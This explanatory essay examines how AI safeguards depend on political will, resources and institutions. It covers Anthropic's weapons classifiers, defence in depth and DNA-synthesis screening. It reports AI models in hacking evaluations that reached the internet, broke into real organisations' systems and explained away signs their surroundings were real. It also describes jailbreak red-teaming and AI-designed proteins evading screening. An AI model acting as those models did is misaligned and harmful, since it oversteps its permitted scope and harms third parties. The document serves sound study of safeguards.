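# Technical and nontechnical safeguards against harms from general-purpose AI, and why technical solutions need political will and resources

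## What are technical and nontechnical safeguards, and how are they said to depend on each other?

General-purpose AI can do, or be adapted to do, a wide range of tasks. ChatGPT is an example because it drafts letters, writes software and answers medical questions, whereas a spam filter is "narrow" AI because it does only one job. The model is the mathematical core that training produces, and the system is the product built around it, including an interface, filters and links to other software. A developer builds a model and a deployer puts it to use, so a hospital that buys a chatbot from an AI company is a deployer. Some developers publish a model's trained parameters, called "weights", for anyone to download, run and alter, and nobody can recall such an "open-weight" model after its release.

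The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Clare, Prunkl et al., 2026) sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into three groups. Misuse is deliberate, as when someone uses an image generator to make sexual pictures of a real person without their consent. Malfunctions are failures that cause harm nobody intended, as when a system invents a fact and a user relies on it. Systemic risks come from widespread use, even if every system works as designed. Clare and colleagues found no effect of AI on overall employment so far, but they found some signs of falling demand for early-career workers in exposed occupations such as writing, and a chatbot filter would not restore those jobs.

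A technical safeguard is a measure built into or around an AI system to prevent, detect or limit harm. A nontechnical safeguard has the same aim but works through law, organisations, politics or social life.

Clare and colleagues group technical safeguards by where they act. While building a model, developers can filter dangerous material out of the training data and train the model to refuse harmful requests. They also use red-teaming, meaning authorised attempts to make a system fail, to find weaknesses that remain after training. Once the system is in use, they can monitor and control it, often with a classifier, a model that sorts inputs or outputs into allowed and disallowed. Other tools track the wider ecosystem of models and content. One is provenance marking, which uses watermarks or signed metadata to show how a picture or text was made. Nontechnical measures exist for each of these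 stages.

| Where the measure acts | Technical safeguards | Nontechnical safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Building the model | Data filtering, refusal training, red-teaming | Laws that require risk assessment, outside audits, frontier safety frameworks |
| The system in use | Classifiers, monitoring of user accounts, confinement of AI agents to a closed environment | Duties to report incidents, liability for damage, staff with authority to halt a system |
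| The wider ecosystem | Provenance marking, detectors of AI-made content, tools that identify a model | Public education, emergency planning, stronger critical infrastructure |

A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy on which safeguards it will apply when a model reaches specified levels of risk. Twelve companies published or updated one in 2025. Education, emergency planning and stronger infrastructure support societal resilience, which is the ability of people, institutions and infrastructure to withstand and recover from harm.

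Technical and nontechnical safeguards overlap. Clare and colleagues list human oversight as a technical safeguard, but a person who approves an AI system's decisions needs training, time and the authority to reject them, which only an employer can provide. No single safeguard is reliable, so safety engineers layer several so that one can prevent harm when another fails (defence in depth). This approach fails when a shared cause defeats several layers at once (common-cause failure).

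### The claim and the people who made it

In November 2023, governments met at Bletchley Park in England for the first AI Safety Summit. The countries present, the European Union and the United Nations agreed to support a scientific report on advanced AI, chaired by Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal. Six months later, 75 experts, including a panel nominated by 30 countries, the EU and the UN, had produced an interim version, the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024). The writers controlled its content. Their task was to summarise the science, and they left the choice of policies to policymakers.

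The writers opened their chapter on technical methods by explaining that political, legal and social interventions were outside its scope but "equally important for addressing risks". They added that "no technical solutions are implemented in a vacuum". They concluded that effective approaches would need "the resources and political will to implement technical solutions", as well as several technical and nontechnical safeguards working together.

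The writers cited no study for the word "equally", and they could hardly have tested it because their review left out one side of the comparison. Elsewhere, they gave reasons to think that politics matters: developers who compete for market share may have little incentive to invest in safety, and regulators struggle to keep pace. One panel member, Ciarán Seoighe of Science Foundation Ireland, stated for the record that future editions should cover regulatory approaches as well as technical solutions.

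The wording changed a year later, after more than 100 people from 11 countries met in Singapore in April 2025 to agree on priorities for AI safety research. They came from universities, AI companies, governments and civil society, and did not speak for their employers. *Singapore Consensus* (Tegmark, Mindermann and colleagues, 2025), the resulting document, called technical solutions "necessary" but "not sufficient" for the overall safety of AI. It too left out policy research. A second conference, with participants from 13 countries, followed in May 2026. Its document said that technical solutions alone would be "far from sufficient" and that scientific progress might not even be the main bottleneck, partly because existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents.

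These statements make different claims. "Equally important" compares the importance of the two kinds of safeguard, while "necessary but not sufficient" would be true whether technical work did nine tenths of the job or one tenth. The suggestion that science may not be the bottleneck goes further, because it bears on where additional effort should go.

The three statements are not independent of each other. Bengio chaired the interim report and sat on the committees behind both Singapore texts, and two researchers, Sören Mindermann and Stephen Casper, helped to write all three. The statements still carry some weight because technical researchers were playing down how much their own field can do, in documents partly meant to attract money to it. But they are claims about politics by experts who mostly study other subjects.

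### Political will and resources

People tend to notice political will only when it is missing, an old complaint that *Defining Political Will* (Post, Raile and Raile, 2010) addresses. If the only evidence that political will is missing is that nothing happened, then the claim that safeguards need political will is true whatever happens and explains nothing.

Their remedy was to define political will as the degree to which the decision-makers who count are committed to one particular solution for one particular problem. Take a proposal to make developers watermark AI-made images. Political will for it exists if four conditions hold:

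- The supporters include enough of the people who could pass, block or enforce the measure.
- They share an understanding of the problem and have put it on the formal agenda.
- Their support is committed.
- They agree on watermarking as a remedy that might work.

An observer can gauge much of a legislature's political will before the vote by checking whether the bill includes funding and penalties, whether officials have analysts working on it, and whether its backers have made statements they couldn't retract without political damage. A legislature may strongly support watermarks but have no will to license AI developers.

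Political will here means the commitment of enough decision-makers, in government or in a company, to accept the sacrifices a particular measure requires. Post and colleagues had public policy in mind, but this wider sense also covers companies, where the decision-makers are executives, directors and large investors, and the sacrifice may be a delayed release.

Resources are the money, skilled staff, computing power, time and access to information that a measure needs. Post and colleagues treat capacity as part of political will, because an analyst could otherwise mistake empty gestures for commitment. Participants in *Policy Inertia on Regulating Food Marketing to Children*, a case study of Malaysia, described lack of will and lack of capacity as separate obstacles. One government official there said that the health ministry lacked the capacity to monitor or enforce the rules, so the advertising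 industry took on that role. For AI it seems better to keep will and capacity separate, because a willing regulator that lacks engineers needs a budget and time to recruit them, but these would not give an unwilling regulator a reason to act.

Political will and resources overlap in the budget. *Policy action points and approaches to promote fertility care in The Gambia* draws on a scale by Fox and colleagues (2015) that runs from expressed commitment (words) through institutional commitment (policies and guidelines) to budgetary commitment (money). Expressed commitment without a plan or a budget counts as rhetoric.

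Pedley (2024) warned in *Understanding change as politics not political will*, a note for development officials published by the UK government, that an apparent lack of will often hides a collective action problem. Everyone involved may want a change while each waits for the others to pay for it, or they may fail to coordinate. Competing AI developers could easily be in that position, and urging any one of them to care more would then achieve little.

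### Four claims that are often run together

The interim report's sentence about resources and political will contains several claims. They need different evidence, and some could be true while others are false.

One claim is that technical measures are not enough, because harm remains even when a developer competently applies the best available methods. Today's methods leave gaps, and Clare and colleagues report that developers still cannot fully prevent their systems from giving users instructions for crimes. But this is evidence about current methods, and better ones could close the gaps. A stronger version of the claim is that even perfect methods would leave harm behind. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) supports this version with an analysis of competition. It argues that technical safety research is "insufficient by itself even if technically successful" because the race between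 developers would continue, though it presents this as a conditional assessment, not a proof. A technical fix would count against the claim if it reduced some kind of harm to a tolerable level across many deployers and countries without help from law or public institutions.

A separate claim, about adoption, is that developers and deployers will not take up costly safeguards unless something rewards or compels them. The interim report gives an economic reason. A leading model costs a great deal to develop but little to distribute to each further user, so the developer who is first with the most capable model may capture much of the market, which makes caution expensive. The claim would be supported if companies left a known, affordable safeguard unused until a law, a large customer or a scandal changed their financial incentives, and weakened if companies widely adopted costly safeguards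 without such pressure.

A single incident usually does not support both claims, although people often cite it for both. If a company had not installed a known filter that would have stopped the harm, the incident supports the claim about adoption and is, if anything, evidence that the technique would have been enough.

Safeguards also depend on the institutions that run and check them after they are adopted. In aviation and medical devices, developers must present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the product stays below the regulator's risk limits. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* points out that this works only if the regulator, or a suitable third party, has the expertise to judge the argument. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which draws lessons from past disasters, argues more generally that how well a fix to one component reduces real-world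 harm depends on the governance around it. *Systemization of Knowledge (SoK)* (2026), a review of AI safety for young people, describes governance proposals meant to keep safeguards from failing when the people responsible for them lack authority, funding or capacity. These sources offer arguments and warnings more than measurements. A direct test would compare the same safeguard in well-staffed and badly staffed organisations, and equal performance in both would be evidence against the claim.

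Policy also depends on technical tools. A rule that developers must label AI-made images achieves little if anyone can strip the label off, and Clare and colleagues note that people can remove or forge watermarks. Similarly, some privacy regulations require AI developers to minimize their use of personal data, but the interim report questions how far they can do this in general-purpose systems. Cases where regulators could not enforce a rule until a test or tool became available would support the claim that policy needs technical tools, though some laws may work without them. For example, a prosecutor enforcing a ban on distributing sexual deepfakes may be able to prove that a person distributed one by ordinary means.

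### How widely researchers share the view

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, offer a rough measure of opinion beyond the official reports. They collected 3,555 papers, about half from AI ethics and half from AI safety. AI ethics deals mainly with present harms such as discrimination, while AI safety focuses more on the risks of advancing capabilities. A language model scored how far each paper engaged with the other field and combined the two fields' concerns. Over 95% did little of either. A second language model then read the remaining 163 papers in full and sorted their arguments into 15 themes.

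The second most common theme was "Technical protection is conditional, not sufficient". It appeared in about 112 of the 163 papers, with the share ranging from 62% to 74% depending on how the papers dealt with the other field. Both fields attached conditions or objections to this theme more often than to any other. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh conclude that ethics and safety researchers agree that technical safeguards work only under certain conditions, but disagree about what those conditions are.

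A paper counted towards the theme if it touched on any of the topics grouped there, so the percentages show what share of papers discussed the subject, not what share agreed with the claim. The 163 papers are also an unusual minority, and the researchers did not check the model's sorting into themes against an independent human reading.

"Conditional" may also mean conditional on other safeguards rather than on politics. Both examples that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh give are of safeguards that interfere with each other. Methods that reduce toxic language can bias a model against marginalised groups, and a model that must both resist attacks and protect privacy is harder to train than one that must do only one of these. The theme closest to the claim about adoption, that racing makes safety a collective action problem, appeared in only about one paper in seven.

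## What does it take to turn a safety technique into a working safeguard?

To become a working safeguard, a safety technique that succeeds in an experiment also needs written rules, computing power, staff to handle its mistakes and someone with the authority to keep it switched on. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published a fairly full account of one such safeguard, a classifier that blocks help with biological weapons. Almost all of the account comes from Anthropic's own staff, and some of its figures are for related classifiers that covered chemical weapons, or chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons together.

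### Deciding what to forbid

Someone first has to specify what the filter should block. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) did this with a "constitution", a set of rules in ordinary English that lists both harmful and harmless subjects. The version for chemical weapons lists purifying restricted chemicals as harmful and explaining high-school chemistry as harmless. The harmless subjects are included because a filter trained only on forbidden subjects refuses too many ordinary questions.

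Biology is harder to divide this way because a vaccine researcher and a would-be attacker may need some of the same knowledge. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes a middle category of uses that could be legitimate but are also relevant to weapons. The company consulted biosecurity specialists and then drew the line itself, under its own policy. It focused on sustained help because it expected someone with only basic scientific training to need dozens of answers over weeks or months. The filter is therefore not meant to block single facts that are easy to find elsewhere.

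If no senior person decides what a filter should block, engineers decide each time they label a training example, and customers learn the rule when the filter blocks their requests.

The filter then needs a large set of labelled examples. Sharma and colleagues generated most of theirs by having a "helpful-only" model, one not trained to refuse requests, write questions and answers for the categories on both lists. They then translated and paraphrased the examples and added known jailbreaks, prompting tricks that bypass a model's safeguards. Outside contractors supplied harmless conversations, so the team did not have to train on customers' chats.

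The developer pays for all this, and a developer who spends less gets a weaker filter, because accuracy rose with both the amount and the variety of the data. It would be hard for a university or a regulator to do the work instead, because they would need a capable model with its refusals removed, and developers have good reasons not to share one.

### Testing the filter and setting the threshold

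Anthropic ran the first round of human testing as a competition through HackerOne, a company that connects businesses with security testers. It invited 405 people, and about 183 actively took part. Anthropic offered a prize of up to $15,000 for a "universal jailbreak", a single method that would extract detailed answers to nearly all of ten forbidden questions. Sharma and colleagues estimated from usage logs that the testers spent about 4,720 hours, with a plausible range from 3,242 to 7,417. Anthropic paid out $95,000, or roughly $20 an hour on the central estimate. No tester submitted a single method that got the model to answer all ten questions in even half the detail an unprotected model would give.

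One report did seem to succeed. The classifier had correctly flagged the answer, but a fault in the software around it let testers receive up to 128 more tokens (words or parts of words) afterwards. Anthropic would have missed this fault if it had tested only the classifier.

The prototype had a much bigger drawback, because it refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. This kind of classifier produces a score, and people choose the score at which it blocks. A lower threshold stops more attacks but also blocks more legitimate questions, such as those from students. For the next version, Sharma and colleagues first set limits on false alarms, such as no more than half a percentage point of extra refusals on one set of ordinary conversations. They then looked for the thresholds that stopped the most attacks within those limits.

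No experiment can establish how many biologists' requests a model should refuse in order to stop one attacker. Product managers want few refusals and safety staff want few missed attacks, so someone senior to both has to decide. Otherwise the decision will probably depend on complaints, because refused customers complain while a missed attack may go unnoticed.

The improved version blocked 95% of a large set of automated attacks, compared with 14% for the same model without the filter. It refused 0.38 percentage points more of ordinary traffic and needed 23.7% more computing. But when the paper came out, this version had faced only automated attacks. The thousands of hours of human testing were on the prototype, which refused 44% of traffic.

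A rate of 0.38% sounds negligible. Suppose a service handles a million harmless requests a day and the filter wrongly refuses 0.38% of them:

- It refuses 3,800 harmless requests a day, or about 1.4 million a year.
- If a person spends five minutes checking each refusal, the checks take about 317 hours a day, which is full-time work for about 40 people.
- If another ten requests a day are truly dangerous and the filter catches 95% of them, reviewers find one real case for every 400 or so that they open.

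At 0.05%, the filter refuses 500 harmless requests a day, and five or six reviewers could check them all. The review times and the number of dangerous requests are invented, but the pattern holds whenever real attacks are rare. An average also doesn't show which users are refused most often. Sharma and colleagues measured the 0.38% increase in refusals on 5,000 randomly chosen conversations, which is about 19 conversations, and the increase was more noticeable among harmless chemistry questions.

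### Running it on every request

The extra computing is a permanent cost. A company that spends $100 million a year on running its model would spend almost $24 million more with the 2025 filter. Either the developer absorbs this or customers pay higher prices. Someone must also ensure that the filter covers every route to the model, including the cloud services of other companies that resell access to it, because attackers can use any route left unfiltered.

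Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, reduced these burdens with a two-stage filter. The first stage, called a probe, is a small calculation on the internal numbers a language model produces while it writes an answer. The probe takes almost no computing power, so it can screen every exchange. It sends about 5.5% of exchanges to a larger classifier, which reads the question and the answer together. Because a false alarm from the probe leads only to a second check, the probe can be set to flag far more exchanges than a filter that refuses people outright.

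| Version | Ordinary traffic refused | Extra computing | Testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype (Sharma and colleagues) | About 44% | Much more than the improved version | About 4,720 hours by people |
| Improved version (Sharma and colleagues) | 0.38 percentage points more than without the filter | 23.7% | Automated attacks |
| Two-stage successor (Cunningham and colleagues) | 0.05% | About 1% | About 1,736 hours by people |

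Cunningham and colleagues measured the successor's refusal rate by running it in the background on live traffic for a month. Anthropic reports an 87% drop in refusals, which is correct if the starting point is 0.38%. But they also measured a later build of the older design, which refused only 0.073% of live traffic, and from that starting point the drop is about a third. The saving in computing is clearer, since the successor needs about 3.5% as much as the older design.

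Testers made about 198,000 attempts against the successor and found one serious weakness but no universal jailbreak. This is encouraging, but testers also found no universal jailbreak in an earlier competition against an intermediate version, and experts working outside that competition then found some with considerable effort and automated tools.

Cheaper filters may need less political pressure to be adopted, but the remaining steps depend mostly on staff and authority, which do not become easier to obtain in the same way.

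### Reviews, appeals and updates

Once the filter is running, someone has to review what it catches and misses. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes a second set of classifiers that examine conversations afterwards, and can be larger and slower than the live filter because no customer is waiting for them. They help staff find successful jailbreaks and count false alarms, though privacy rules limit how long the company keeps conversations. The company has to pay the reviewers and decide how much evidence they need before dismissing a warning.

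Anthropic has had trouble with this in model training, where it uses automated monitors to check training exercises because a faulty exercise can teach a model to cheat. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, so flawed exercises stayed in use longer than they should have.

People whom the filter wrongly refuses need a remedy. Anthropic lets organisations apply for an exemption, and its staff check by hand whether the applicant is legitimate, follows the company's policies and keeps its systems secure. This process suits an established laboratory better than a student with one blocked question. Exemptions let legitimate researchers keep a useful tool, but if they are granted carelessly, an attacker could pose as a trusted customer or steal one's access key. Anthropic treats both as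 possible routes to misuse.

Attackers also learn, so the filter needs regular updates. Anthropic pays between $1,500 and $26,000 for reports of universal jailbreaks and hires other firms to watch public forums and black markets for new ones. Staff can then use a language model to write many variations of a new attack and retrain the filter on them. In one trial, Anthropic took about 16,000 prompts from earlier testing and retrained the filter on variations of the older half. The success rate of attacks in the newer half fell from 11% to 0.53%. Retraining took under an hour and checking took another hour or two, though the new filter could take days to reach customers.

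The repair also raised the rate of false alarms on a set of difficult but harmless biology questions from 17.9% to 21.5%. Anthropic thought more examples of harmless advanced biology would probably fix this. But someone has to order that second repair, and the people who handle urgent attacks may have little reason to do so. If no one does, a filter could become stricter with every emergency until biologists stop using the product.

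### Showing that it works

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its "AI Safety Level 3" (ASL-3) protections. Under the company's frontier safety framework, these apply to models that could significantly help people with basic scientific training make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. At first the live filter covered only biological weapons.

Before the release, Anthropic had to argue that its safeguards met its own standard. It said it could not set a precise numerical target because nobody has solid statistics on how often AI would help someone make such a weapon. Instead, it set out to identify the most likely routes to harm and put significant obstacles in them. As evidence, it cited a public challenge to break an earlier filter. Of the 339 people who got past the filter on the first question, only four got past it on all eight, and they needed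 50 hours on average.

Anthropic also expected that a highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreak would be available on at most one day in every five to ten, or up to 73 days a year. The company considers this tolerable because an attacker would need help for weeks or months and because jailbreaks tend to make a model's answers worse. That reasoning is plausible, but it depends on a theory of how attackers would work, and Anthropic keeps the details secret to avoid helping them. The company wrote the standard, interpreted it and judged that it had passed, while outsiders saw an edited version of the argument.

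The filter would also be useless if someone stole the model's weights and ran them elsewhere. ASL-3 therefore required stronger security, and Anthropic introduced more than 100 new security controls. An employee who needs access to the weights must now use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission expires after a limited time. The company also began to restrict how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights, because a very large file is hard to steal over a slow connection.

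Under the framework, 5–10% of employees were expected to work on security. When the protections took effect, 5.2% did, including people in "security-adjacent" roles. Outside auditors reviewed an early design of the controls and suggested improvements. Even so, the standard does not cover state-sponsored hackers who target the company specifically, or employees with regular access to the systems that process the weights.

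Anthropic had not established that Claude Opus 4 needed these protections, but it could not rule out the need, so it applied them as a precaution. Its executives showed political will within the company by accepting a definite burden to avoid a harm that might never have occurred. They could also withdraw that support, and Anthropic reserved the right to turn the protections off if further tests showed that the model did not need them.

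### Safety as a property of the whole chain

Jens Rasmussen, a Danish researcher who studied safety in older industries, argued in 1997 that safety depends on decisions at every level, from lawmakers and regulators through company managers to the staff who do the hazardous work. Laws, budgets and instructions pass down through these levels, and information about what actually happens has to pass back up. Accidents can occur even when people at each level make sensible decisions, because none of them can see how the decisions combine.

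Rasmussen also explained why safe practices decay. Managers are under pressure to cut costs, and staff look for easier ways to do their work. These pressures are constant, whereas the need for caution is easy to forget while nothing goes wrong. Working practices drift towards the limit of what is safe, and people may discover that limit only by crossing it. For example, a biological weapons filter whose classifier did very well in testing could still weaken if managers loosened the threshold after complaints, reviewers got twice as many cases per shift, and staff approved exemptions for familiar customers without checking them.

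Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed a similar view for systems that rely on software. She argues that accidents often happen even when every component works as intended, because the components interact in ways nobody planned for. Engineers therefore have to identify hazards in the system as a whole and design both the technology and its management to control those hazards.

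In *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), Roel Dobbe of Delft University of Technology uses Leveson's work to criticise the first full International AI Safety Report for treating safety as a matter of making models reliable. He argues that reliability is not enough for safety, because an accurate facial recognition system can help a malicious user persecute people more effectively. He adds that it is not always necessary either. Weather forecasts are sometimes wrong, but aircraft can fly safely because pilots receive new measurements and are trained to respond to them.

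Dobbe thinks general-purpose AI makes the problem worse through what Leveson calls the "curse of flexibility". Software has no physical limit comparable to the strength of steel in a bridge, so developers keep adding functions and patches until nobody understands what the program should do. He concludes that "safe general-purpose AI" is a contradiction in terms, and that many safety-critical jobs should use simpler systems.

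### The test environment that was not closed

A failure at Anthropic in 2026 supports part of Dobbe's argument. The company tests its models' hacking ability with exercises in simulated computer networks, and an outside firm called Irregular runs some of these exercises. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that Anthropic told the models they had no internet access, when a misunderstanding between the two companies had left them connected. In three incidents, models reached the internet and entered the systems of real organisations.

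The earliest incidents happened in April, but neither company noticed until late July. Anthropic started looking only after OpenAI disclosed its own incident, and then reviewed 141,006 test runs. The two affected organisations that Anthropic could reach hadn't noticed anything either. In September, Anthropic revealed a fourth incident that its first search had missed, according to Infosecurity Magazine. It had widened the search to 481 million transcripts and found no others.

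Anthropic listed several measures that could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely, including checking for open connections before the tests, monitoring the tests as they ran, and reading the records more thoroughly afterwards. These were ordinary precautions that required no scientific advance. Either company could have taken them, but apparently neither made sure that somebody did.

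Anthropic had committed resources to security, but not where the failure occurred. The company says it had moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and paused most new product features. That effort overlooked tests, especially those on other companies' systems, where Anthropic had relied largely on a single layer of defence.

Yet better management would not have solved everything. In July, Anthropic regarded the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, but a month later it also named two faults in the models. The models tended to explain away evidence that their surroundings were real, and they were willing to do harm to complete a narrow task. One model continued after recognising that it had probably reached a real company's systems, while a newer model stopped when it reached the same conclusion. Three incidents are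 too few to show that newer models are safer.

This is the main reply to Dobbe. A sealed test environment would have contained the models without fixing their faults, which might then have appeared somewhere less secure. His weather example has a similar limit. Pilots can correct for a bad forecast, but once an attacker has read an answer about a weapon, it is too late to correct it. In such cases, good management cannot replace an accurate model and filter. Dobbe is right that technical repair is not enough, but that does not mean unreliable models can do without it.

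Anthropic has since added a classifier that detects attempts to leave a test environment, blocks the action and alerts a person. It also asked its testing partners to check before each test that the environment is closed. Anthropic has signed an agreement that gives METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, wide access to records and staff for an initial eight weeks. METR's independent investigation may show how well the company has diagnosed the problem.

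### Organisations that buy AI

Anthropic could search its own records and retrain its own models, but most deployers can do neither, and the developer's safeguards may not address their risks. For example, a biological weapons filter will not stop a police officer's AI system from leaving a crucial detail out of a witness statement.

*Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (Relins and Birks, 2026) examines this problem in British policing. Police forces have used narrow AI for years, for example to compare faces. To build a narrow system, developers have to define the task, collect examples of correct answers and measure the errors. A buyer can then ask how often the system is wrong and whether it is wrong more often for some groups of people. With a general-purpose model, someone can create a new police application by writing a prompt. Nobody has to define a correct answer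 first, so the application may have no measured error rate.

Testing afterwards is difficult too. A good summary of a case file can take many forms, and a bad one may omit something important even if every sentence in it is true. Results from one task may be a poor guide to performance on another, and the supplier can change the model after a police force has tested it. A force that uses a commercial model over the internet cannot inspect its internal workings. Relins and Birks conclude that police forces have no body of evidence to consult before they deploy such a system, and that most of the organisations involved cannot scrutinise suppliers' claims.

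The usual safeguard is to have an officer check the output. To notice that a summary has left something out, the officer must already know the file or read it, and reading it uses up the time the system was supposed to save. A force that bought the system because it was short of staff will be under pressure to check less, much as Rasmussen's account would predict. Restricting careful checks to "high-stakes" uses may not help much, because a routine incident summary can become high-stakes when a supervisor relies on it to decide whether a child needs protection.

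Relins and Birks make a conceptual argument. They did not test any system, and they probably overstate their case in places. Checking is sometimes much quicker than doing the work, as when an officer compares a quotation with a recording. A police force could also have experienced officers and the AI system summarise the same closed cases, then compare what each left out. This trial would have to cover each important use and be repeated after major changes to the model, which few forces could afford alone. Relins and Birks therefore recommend that forces prefer narrow systems where these can do the job. They also want forces to pause operational use of general-purpose AI until an independent body with the power to decide which uses may go ahead has gathered the evidence.

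## How much protection do several safeguards give together?

Defence in depth is standard practice in dangerous industries. A nuclear power station has emergency cooling in case the reactor overheats, and a containment building in case the cooling fails. An extra layer usually helps at least a little, but how much it helps depends on whether it fails for the same reasons as the others.

James Reason, a psychologist who studied accidents in aviation, medicine and nuclear power, pictured safeguards as slices of Swiss cheese. Every slice has holes, and an accident happens when the holes line up and let a hazard pass through every slice. Some holes come from mistakes by people doing the work, such as a reviewer who dismisses a correct warning. Others come from earlier decisions by designers and managers, such as understaffing a review team. Reason called these latent conditions. They can go unnoticed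 for years, and one can open holes in several slices.

### Failures that safeguards share

Suppose a company has three safeguards and each misses 10% of harmful requests. If their failures are independent, a harmful request that gets past one safeguard is no more likely than any other to get past the next. Then 10% of harmful requests get past the first safeguard, 1% get past the first two, and 0.1% get past all three.

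Real safeguards are seldom so independent. In 2011 a tsunami flooded most of the emergency generators at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan, so having many of them did not save the reactors. A filter and a model trained to refuse could likewise fail together if both learned from the same examples and those examples left out a new kind of attack.

Karl Fleming, an American nuclear engineer, developed a simple way to account for such common-cause failures in the 1970s. His beta-factor model splits each safeguard's failures into a fraction, β, that hits all the safeguards together and a remainder that hits each one separately. If there are *n* safeguards and each misses a share *q* of cases, the share that gets past all of them is roughly:

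βq + ((1 − β)q)ⁿ

Suppose β is 0.1. Each safeguard still misses 10% of cases, but 1% of all cases now get past all three for a shared reason. Each safeguard misses another 9% independently, so all three miss the same case by chance only about 0.07% of the time (0.09 × 0.09 × 0.09). In total, about 1.07% of cases get past all three safeguards, more than ten times the earlier figure.

| Safeguards in place | Harmful cases that get through |
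|---|---|
| Three that each miss 10%, with independent failures | 0.1% |
| The same three, with a tenth of failures shared | 1.07% |
| Four of the same kind, with a tenth of failures shared | 1.01% |
| The three, plus an unrelated safeguard that misses half of all cases | 0.54% |
| The three, plus a safeguard that misses half of cases and also stops working in every shared failure | 1.04% |

A fourth safeguard of the same kind barely helps because it does nothing about the shared 1%. A safeguard that misses half of all cases, but for unrelated reasons, halves the total failure rate, including the shared part. So a mediocre nontechnical safeguard can add more protection than another good technical one. For example, a check on customers' identities might stop only half of attackers, but a new trick for fooling the model would not help anyone pass it.

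The advantage disappears if one decision weakens both the filters and the identity check. Suppose a manager saves money by dismissing the engineers who update the filters and the investigators who check customers. The identity check then fails when the filters do, as in the last row of the table, and the company would have done slightly better to buy a fourth filter.

These figures are illustrative. They assume that every case meets every safeguard, that a shared failure defeats all the similar safeguards at once, and that an attacker tries only once. They also assume that all attackers are equally skilled, which can make layers look much stronger than they are. Suppose unskilled users make nine in ten attempts and each safeguard misses 1% of these, while experts make the rest and each safeguard misses 91% of theirs. Each safeguard still misses 10% of attempts on average, but about 7.5% of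 all attempts now get past all three, almost all of them by experts. This happens because the experts' attempts are hard for every safeguard to stop, even if the safeguards have no fault in common. A developer that tests mostly with easy attacks may not notice.

Protection also depends on how many attempts an attacker can make. A person with a 1.07% chance of success on each attempt has about a two in three chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts, if the attempts are independent. Closing an account after a few suspicious requests can therefore help more than its detection rate suggests, because the attacker loses the remaining attempts.

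### Routes without safeguards

Layered safeguards reduce harmful use only on the services that have them. Suppose 20% of harmful use goes through providers without any safeguards, and the other 80% goes through providers with the three safeguards with shared failures described above. All of the unprotected 20% gets through, along with 1.07% of the rest, for a total of nearly 21%. Making the existing safeguards perfect would lower this total only to 20%. Extending the same three imperfect safeguards to half of the unprotected use would lower it to about 11%.

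Determined users can also switch to a provider without safeguards, or run an open-weight model without the developer's filters. If half of the cases that careful providers block reappear where there are no safeguards, about 60% of all harmful cases get through. A company can improve its own safeguards but cannot make its competitors adopt any, so laws and shared standards may help more by extending safeguards to more providers than by improving any one filter.

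### From a chatbot to a DNA order

Protection against AI-assisted biological weapons combines several layers. The developer trains its model to refuse dangerous requests and may add a filter like Anthropic's. A weapon requires more than information, though, and someone who wanted to turn a digital design into biological material would usually need synthetic DNA, which scientists order from specialist companies or make on a benchtop machine. A careful company checks who the customer is and uses software to compare the order with known dangerous sequences. Governments can legally require these checks and punish people who evade them.

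These layers would probably fail for different reasons. A chatbot filter examines language, while DNA screening examines a biological sequence, and separate companies run them. Customer checks look at who is ordering and why. *Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology* explains that the risk depends on both of these, as well as on what is ordered.

But AI could weaken the screening step. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (2025), Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues used freely available AI tools to design variants of dangerous proteins on a computer, then tested whether DNA companies' screening software would recognise them. Thousands went undetected. The researchers worked with the software's makers to write and install patches. An earlier version of the paper, *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic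 Acid Synthesis Orders*, reports that the patched tools detected on average 97% of the variants that computer predictions rated as more likely to work.

This repair was quick and substantial, and it took place while screening was still voluntary for much of the industry. That is some evidence that companies improve safeguards even without legal pressure. But the 97% is an average across tools, and it applies to the designs that were most likely to work according to computer predictions. The researchers had not made the proteins to test whether they worked.

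Ikonomova, Wittmann and colleagues examined that question in a laboratory, using harmless proteins as substitutes (*Experimental Evaluation of AI-Driven Protein Design Risks Using Safe Biological Proxies*, 2025). AI tools could produce designs whose predicted structure resembled the original protein's, but these did not necessarily keep its activity. The tools could not yet reliably rewrite a protein so that it both worked and escaped screening. Testing the designs also took considerable time, skill and money, which would also hinder an attacker. The original gap therefore seems to have been less dangerous than the number of missed designs suggested, at least with the tools of 2025.

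A second study, *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026), tested the patched software under harder conditions, running four screening tools on material from about 5,500 designs. Two tools performed well without further changes. Of the other two, one missed too many dangerous designs and the other raised too many false alarms, but updated versions of both did better. Because the study used designs that at least three of the four tools had caught before, it shows how well detection held up under these harder conditions, not what share of all possible designs the tools would catch.

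The study also found a likely common cause of failure. Current tools detect dangerous sequences largely by their resemblance to known ones, so Wittmann and colleagues expect the tools to become less effective as AI gets better at designing unfamiliar proteins. If a company bought a second tool of this type, it would likely fail for the same reason as the first. Software that predicts what a sequence does could fail differently, but none was ready for everyday use when the study came out in July 2026. The researchers think screeners will probably also need wider context, including information about the customer. Checking the customer may be a weaker test than the software, but it does not depend on the sequence looking familiar.

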